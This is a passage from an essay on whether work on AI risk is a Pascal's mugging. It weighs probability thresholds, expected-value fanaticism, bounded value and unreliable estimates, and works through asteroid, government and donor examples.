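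The public can get stuck in the same way. People who see nobody around them doing anything about AI may assume that others have good reasons for ignoring it, while those others may be assuming the same about them. One way to distinguish this from futility is to ask whether you would act if you knew enough other people would. Someone who answers yes can start by telling other people that they would act if enough others did.

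## When a probability is small enough to ignore

If a career has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.2 billion people, its expected value is 8,200 lives saved. Someone could use the same multiplication to justify handing their wallet to a stranger with an absurd story. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and some critics say that people who work on AI risk have fallen for it.

### The mugger's offer

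Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and meets Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. In this story, Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value. The mugger asks for his wallet and promises to bring back 2,000 times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because he finds large promises less believable than small ones. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal. He can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

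Pascal's first answer was good, but it protects him only if his belief shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why it might not. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. One way to formalize the idea that simpler explanations are more likely is to halve a claim's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. 3^^^^3 takes very little information to describe, so including it in the threat lowers the probability slightly but raises the stakes enormously.

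Most people would laugh and walk away, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the mathematics would pay the mugger. Though he had no solution, he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars.

One common reply is that Pascal has no more reason to believe in this mugger than in an unseen "anti-mugger" who rewards people for refusing. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the chances would have to cancel exactly, because any small difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. Bram Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, suggests a more practical answer, which is to tell anyone claiming to be an alien in need that you are saving your money for a real alien and would like some evidence first.

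### The chance of doom and the chance of preventing it

The writer Cory Doctorow doesn't think AI is intelligent or about to become so. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he describes sharing a stage with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a project to build safe systems. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This reminded Doctorow of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they would lose little if wrong and gain eternity if right. He asks how anyone would know they had lost such a bet, since believers in superintelligence can always say it needs more money and more computers.

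The question is fair because astronomers can finish a search for large asteroids, but no number of disappointing AI systems would prove that the next one was harmless. The comparison with Pascal is less fair, because Doctorow describes Bengio as very certain that the danger is coming. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Pascal's mugging*, notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

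But a request to help prevent a likely catastrophe can still be a Pascal's mugging. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, yet you should obviously keep your wallet, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Your decision should depend on the probability that paying him would change the outcome. A reader pointed out that the example works just as well with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

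So a high probability of doom doesn't show that AI safety can't be a mugging, at least for an individual, because the relevant probability is that person's chance of making a difference. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough, since any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because the same is true of people who want the opposite policy, and very few people ever change a president's mind through a friend of a friend. The small number of people now working on AI risk is a better reason to think that one more could matter.

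On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked Thornley's critics whether voting or looking for a breakthrough in cancer treatment was also a Pascal's mugging. Another thought both were poor comparisons with AI safety, where it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have. In this reader's view, voters help maintain democracy even when they don't decide the result, and a cancer researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of contributing to a real advance.

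The point about cancer seems right, and it is a reason to expect less from a career in AI safety, but it doesn't make the career a case of Pascal's mugging. Even the average American's chance of deciding a presidential election, 1 in 60 million, is more than 100 million times better than the odds Pascal accepted in that thought experiment.

### Treating small chances as zero

In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and Buffon observed that such men don't worry about it.

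Buffon's rule solves an old puzzle about gambling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which somebody flips a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible n adds one dollar to the expected value, making it infinite. Yet nobody would pay a fortune to play, and Buffon's rule implies that nobody should. The chance of needing exactly 14 flips is 1 in 16,384, so the rule removes that outcome and all later ones, and the game is worth $13.

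The philosophers Nicholas Smith (*Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*) and Bradley Monton (*How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, 2019) defend versions of the idea that we may ignore small enough probabilities. On this view, Pascal can accept the mugger's arithmetic and still refuse to hand over his wallet. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds a practical reason for caution about tiny probabilities, since people who are used to numbers can reason fairly well about a chance of 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they are likely to confuse themselves more than they learn.

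Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that a chance of 1 in a million or more is never too small to count. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse for it, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis allows that different rules might apply to a chance of 1 in 10⁶⁰.

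He doesn't claim that every probability below 1 in a million is negligible, and Parfit's objection about voting and other public goods would apply to such a rule.

### Objections to a threshold

Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes a principled way to set one and admits that some arbitrariness remains. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but driving slightly over the limit is only slightly more dangerous than driving at it, whereas a probability threshold creates a sudden jump in value. With a threshold of 1 in a million, a 1.01 in a million chance of saving everyone is worth about 8,300 lives, and a 0.99 in a million chance is worth none.

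Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with ignoring all probabilities below a certain level. People who do this cannot prefer a much smaller risk to a very small one, or a mild disaster to an equally improbable terrible one. They also refuse every bet on an event they have ruled out. With a threshold of 1 in a million, they wouldn't pay a cent for a 1 in 2 million chance of winning a billion dollars, although the ticket has an expected value of $500.

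The rule also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In the St Petersburg game, each outcome from the fourteenth flip onwards has a chance below 1 in 10,000. But the chance that the game lasts at least 14 flips is 1 in 8,192, so together those outcomes are too likely to ignore. In a more practical example, Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking adds about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured.

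A defender of thresholds can answer that we should judge the whole habit of not looking, since the same person makes every crossing. This is harder when the acts belong to different people. Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each person rounds their own chance down to zero, nobody tries and the 63% chance of success is lost. When everyone tries, each person's chance of making the difference is even lower, about 0.37 in a million, because someone else may already have succeeded.

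The assumption that the chances are independent matters. Suppose instead that there is only a 1% chance that this kind of work can help at all, and that if it can, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the million of them together now have only about a 1% chance. AI safety may be more like this second case, since many projects rely on the same guesses about how dangerous systems will work. Even so, a 1% chance of preventing extinction is much too large to ignore, so the objection still holds. People who want to ignore small chances should first ask what everyone in their position could achieve together.

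### The cost of counting every chance

Without a threshold, maximising expected value can have equally strange results. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, so it has the higher expected value. The same is true of a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, and of any smaller chance if the number of lives grows in proportion. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is always better than a certain, ordinary benefit.

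Philosophers who defend fanaticism argue that the alternatives are worse. A 99% chance of saving 2,000 people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98% chance of saving 4,000 seems better still. If we keep doubling the number of people and lowering the chance by a hundredth of itself, after 1,375 steps the chance is below 1 in a million and the number of people has more than 400 digits. If every step is an improvement, then the final gamble must be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say either that at some step a very slightly smaller chance isn't worth taking, however many more people it might save, or that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement.

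I can't be both reasonable about each step and reasonable about the last one, a fanatic might say, so something has to give.

This is a serious problem for decision theory, but the case for work on AI doesn't depend on solving it. If we count only people alive today, the doubling stops after about 23 steps because it already includes everyone, and the chance of success is still 79%. The extreme conclusion follows only with far larger numbers of people, which we could get only by speculating about the distant future.

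Such speculation also causes problems for expected value. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the total value of humanity's future may have no defined expected value, because the possible extremes are too large for the average to converge on any number. Someone who relied on that average alone would have to conclude that no real choice is better than any other. Calculations limited to the present population avoid this problem.

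Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that nearly everyone would prefer to maximise expected value over a long series of decisions. The argument works well for the two charities. Over 1,000 choices, the 1% gamble would save about 10,000 people and the sure option 1,000. The gambler would do worse only if every gamble failed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. But if each gamble had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the chance that even one of 1,000 attempts worked would be only one in a million. A person can't make enough choices like that in a lifetime for the average to be much of a guide.

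### Limits on value and the wish to make a difference

A less drastic way to stop the mugger is to cap how good an outcome can be. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says that doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value. If he thought instead that no future could be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, and he would refuse it.

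For AI, the result depends on how high the limit is. A limit far above 8.2 billion lives would not change the value of saving everyone now alive. If saving more than a million lives added no value, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone would be worth only a thousandth of a life. But then everyone dying would be no worse than a million people dying, which is very hard to accept.

Other people dislike gambles that will probably achieve nothing. A donor might prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8.2 billion, even though the gamble saves 8.2 lives on average. This aversion to the risk of making no difference is easy to sympathise with, because most people would like to have done some good by the end of their lives.

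It is different from aversion to disaster, which would favour the work on AI because extinction is the worst of the possible outcomes. It can also be self-defeating. If each of the million people in the earlier example instead saved one life for certain, each would make a difference, but together they would save a million people and give up a 63% chance of saving 8.2 billion, which would probably leave everyone worse off.

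### Probabilities without good evidence

Some critics object more to where the probabilities come from than to their size. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept calculations of asteroid risk but not estimates of AI risk. They argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that her estimates of AI risk are reliable. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, and calculate that detecting this fault with one standard scoring method would take around 100 million forecasts.

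Narayanan and Kapoor warn that multiplying such guesses by billions of lives will seem to justify extreme measures, including a halt to AI development. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. As one reader told them, the uncertainty applies to their position too. Their claim that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk is also a prediction about an unprecedented event.

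A reader of Lewis's essay makes a similar distinction. This reader would accept even a 1 in a trillion chance if it came from a sound model of asteroid impacts, but would heavily discount an equally small number that somebody had more or less made up. Another reader says it is hard to estimate what a year of AI safety work achieves. If the estimate multiplies five guesses and each could be ten times too high, the answer could be 100,000 times too high.

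Lewis agrees that weak evidence should lower the estimate, possibly by several orders of magnitude, but he would then treat the lower figure like any other probability. That seems better than ignoring the estimate.

### An asteroid search, a government and a donor

Three decisions show where these views disagree. The figures for what each option achieves are invented, except where they follow from earlier estimates.

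A planetary defence agency can spend $1 billion on a ten-year search for asteroids at least 140 metres wide. Objects of that size hit about every 20,000 years and astronomers have found about half of them, so the chance that an undiscovered one hits during the decade is about 1 in 4,000. If the search would allow somebody to prevent an impact that would otherwise kill a million people, it saves 250 lives on average. Spending the same money on safer roads, at $10 million per life saved, would save 100 people for certain.

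The government of a country with 340 million people can spend $10 billion on AI safety and lower the chance that they all die by 1 in 100,000, which saves 3,400 lives on average. Spending the same $10 billion on safer roads would save 1,000 lives for certain.

A donor can give $4,000 to a health charity and save about one life, or give it to AI safety for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8.2 billion lives.

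In the table, "yes" means choosing the asteroid search or the AI work over the certain benefit. The fifth row represents aversion to making no difference by treating n lives saved as worth √n, so saving 100 people is worth only ten times as much as saving one.

| View | Asteroid search | Government and AI | Donor and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Yes | No | No |
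| Ignore chances below 1 in a million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lives beyond the first million add nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Aversion to making no difference | No | No | No |
| Divide AI estimates by 100 for weak evidence | Yes | No | No |

Almost every view favors the asteroid search because it addresses a fairly likely disaster of moderate size. But its result under Buffon's threshold depends on the funding period. If an agency asked for money one year at a time, each year's search would have only a 1 in 40,000 chance of mattering, so every annual budget would fail the test even though the ten-year plan passes. Under the same rule, the agency would also ignore impacts that could end humanity, because the chance of one in a decade is about 1 in 10 million on Ord's estimate.

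Aversion to making no difference is the only view in the table that rejects the search, and it is a poor guide for a public body. A donor may reasonably want to know that their own money helped someone, but citizens mainly want to stay alive and don't care whether a particular agency can take the credit.

The government's decision is the most finely balanced. It passes one threshold and fails the other. Dividing the estimate by 100 would reverse the result, because the programme would then save only 34 lives on average, but dividing it by three would not. Here the quality of the evidence about what the money achieves matters more than any theory about tiny probabilities. On Ng's estimate of the total risk, the programme fails even an ordinary expected-value test.

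Only expected value reasoning supports the donor giving to AI safety. But if a million donors each gave $4,000 and their effects added up, together they would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is above both thresholds. A donor who accepts a threshold therefore has to decide whether to apply it to their own gift or to all the gifts combined. A tax of about $12 a person would raise the same $4 billion without requiring donors to make that decision.
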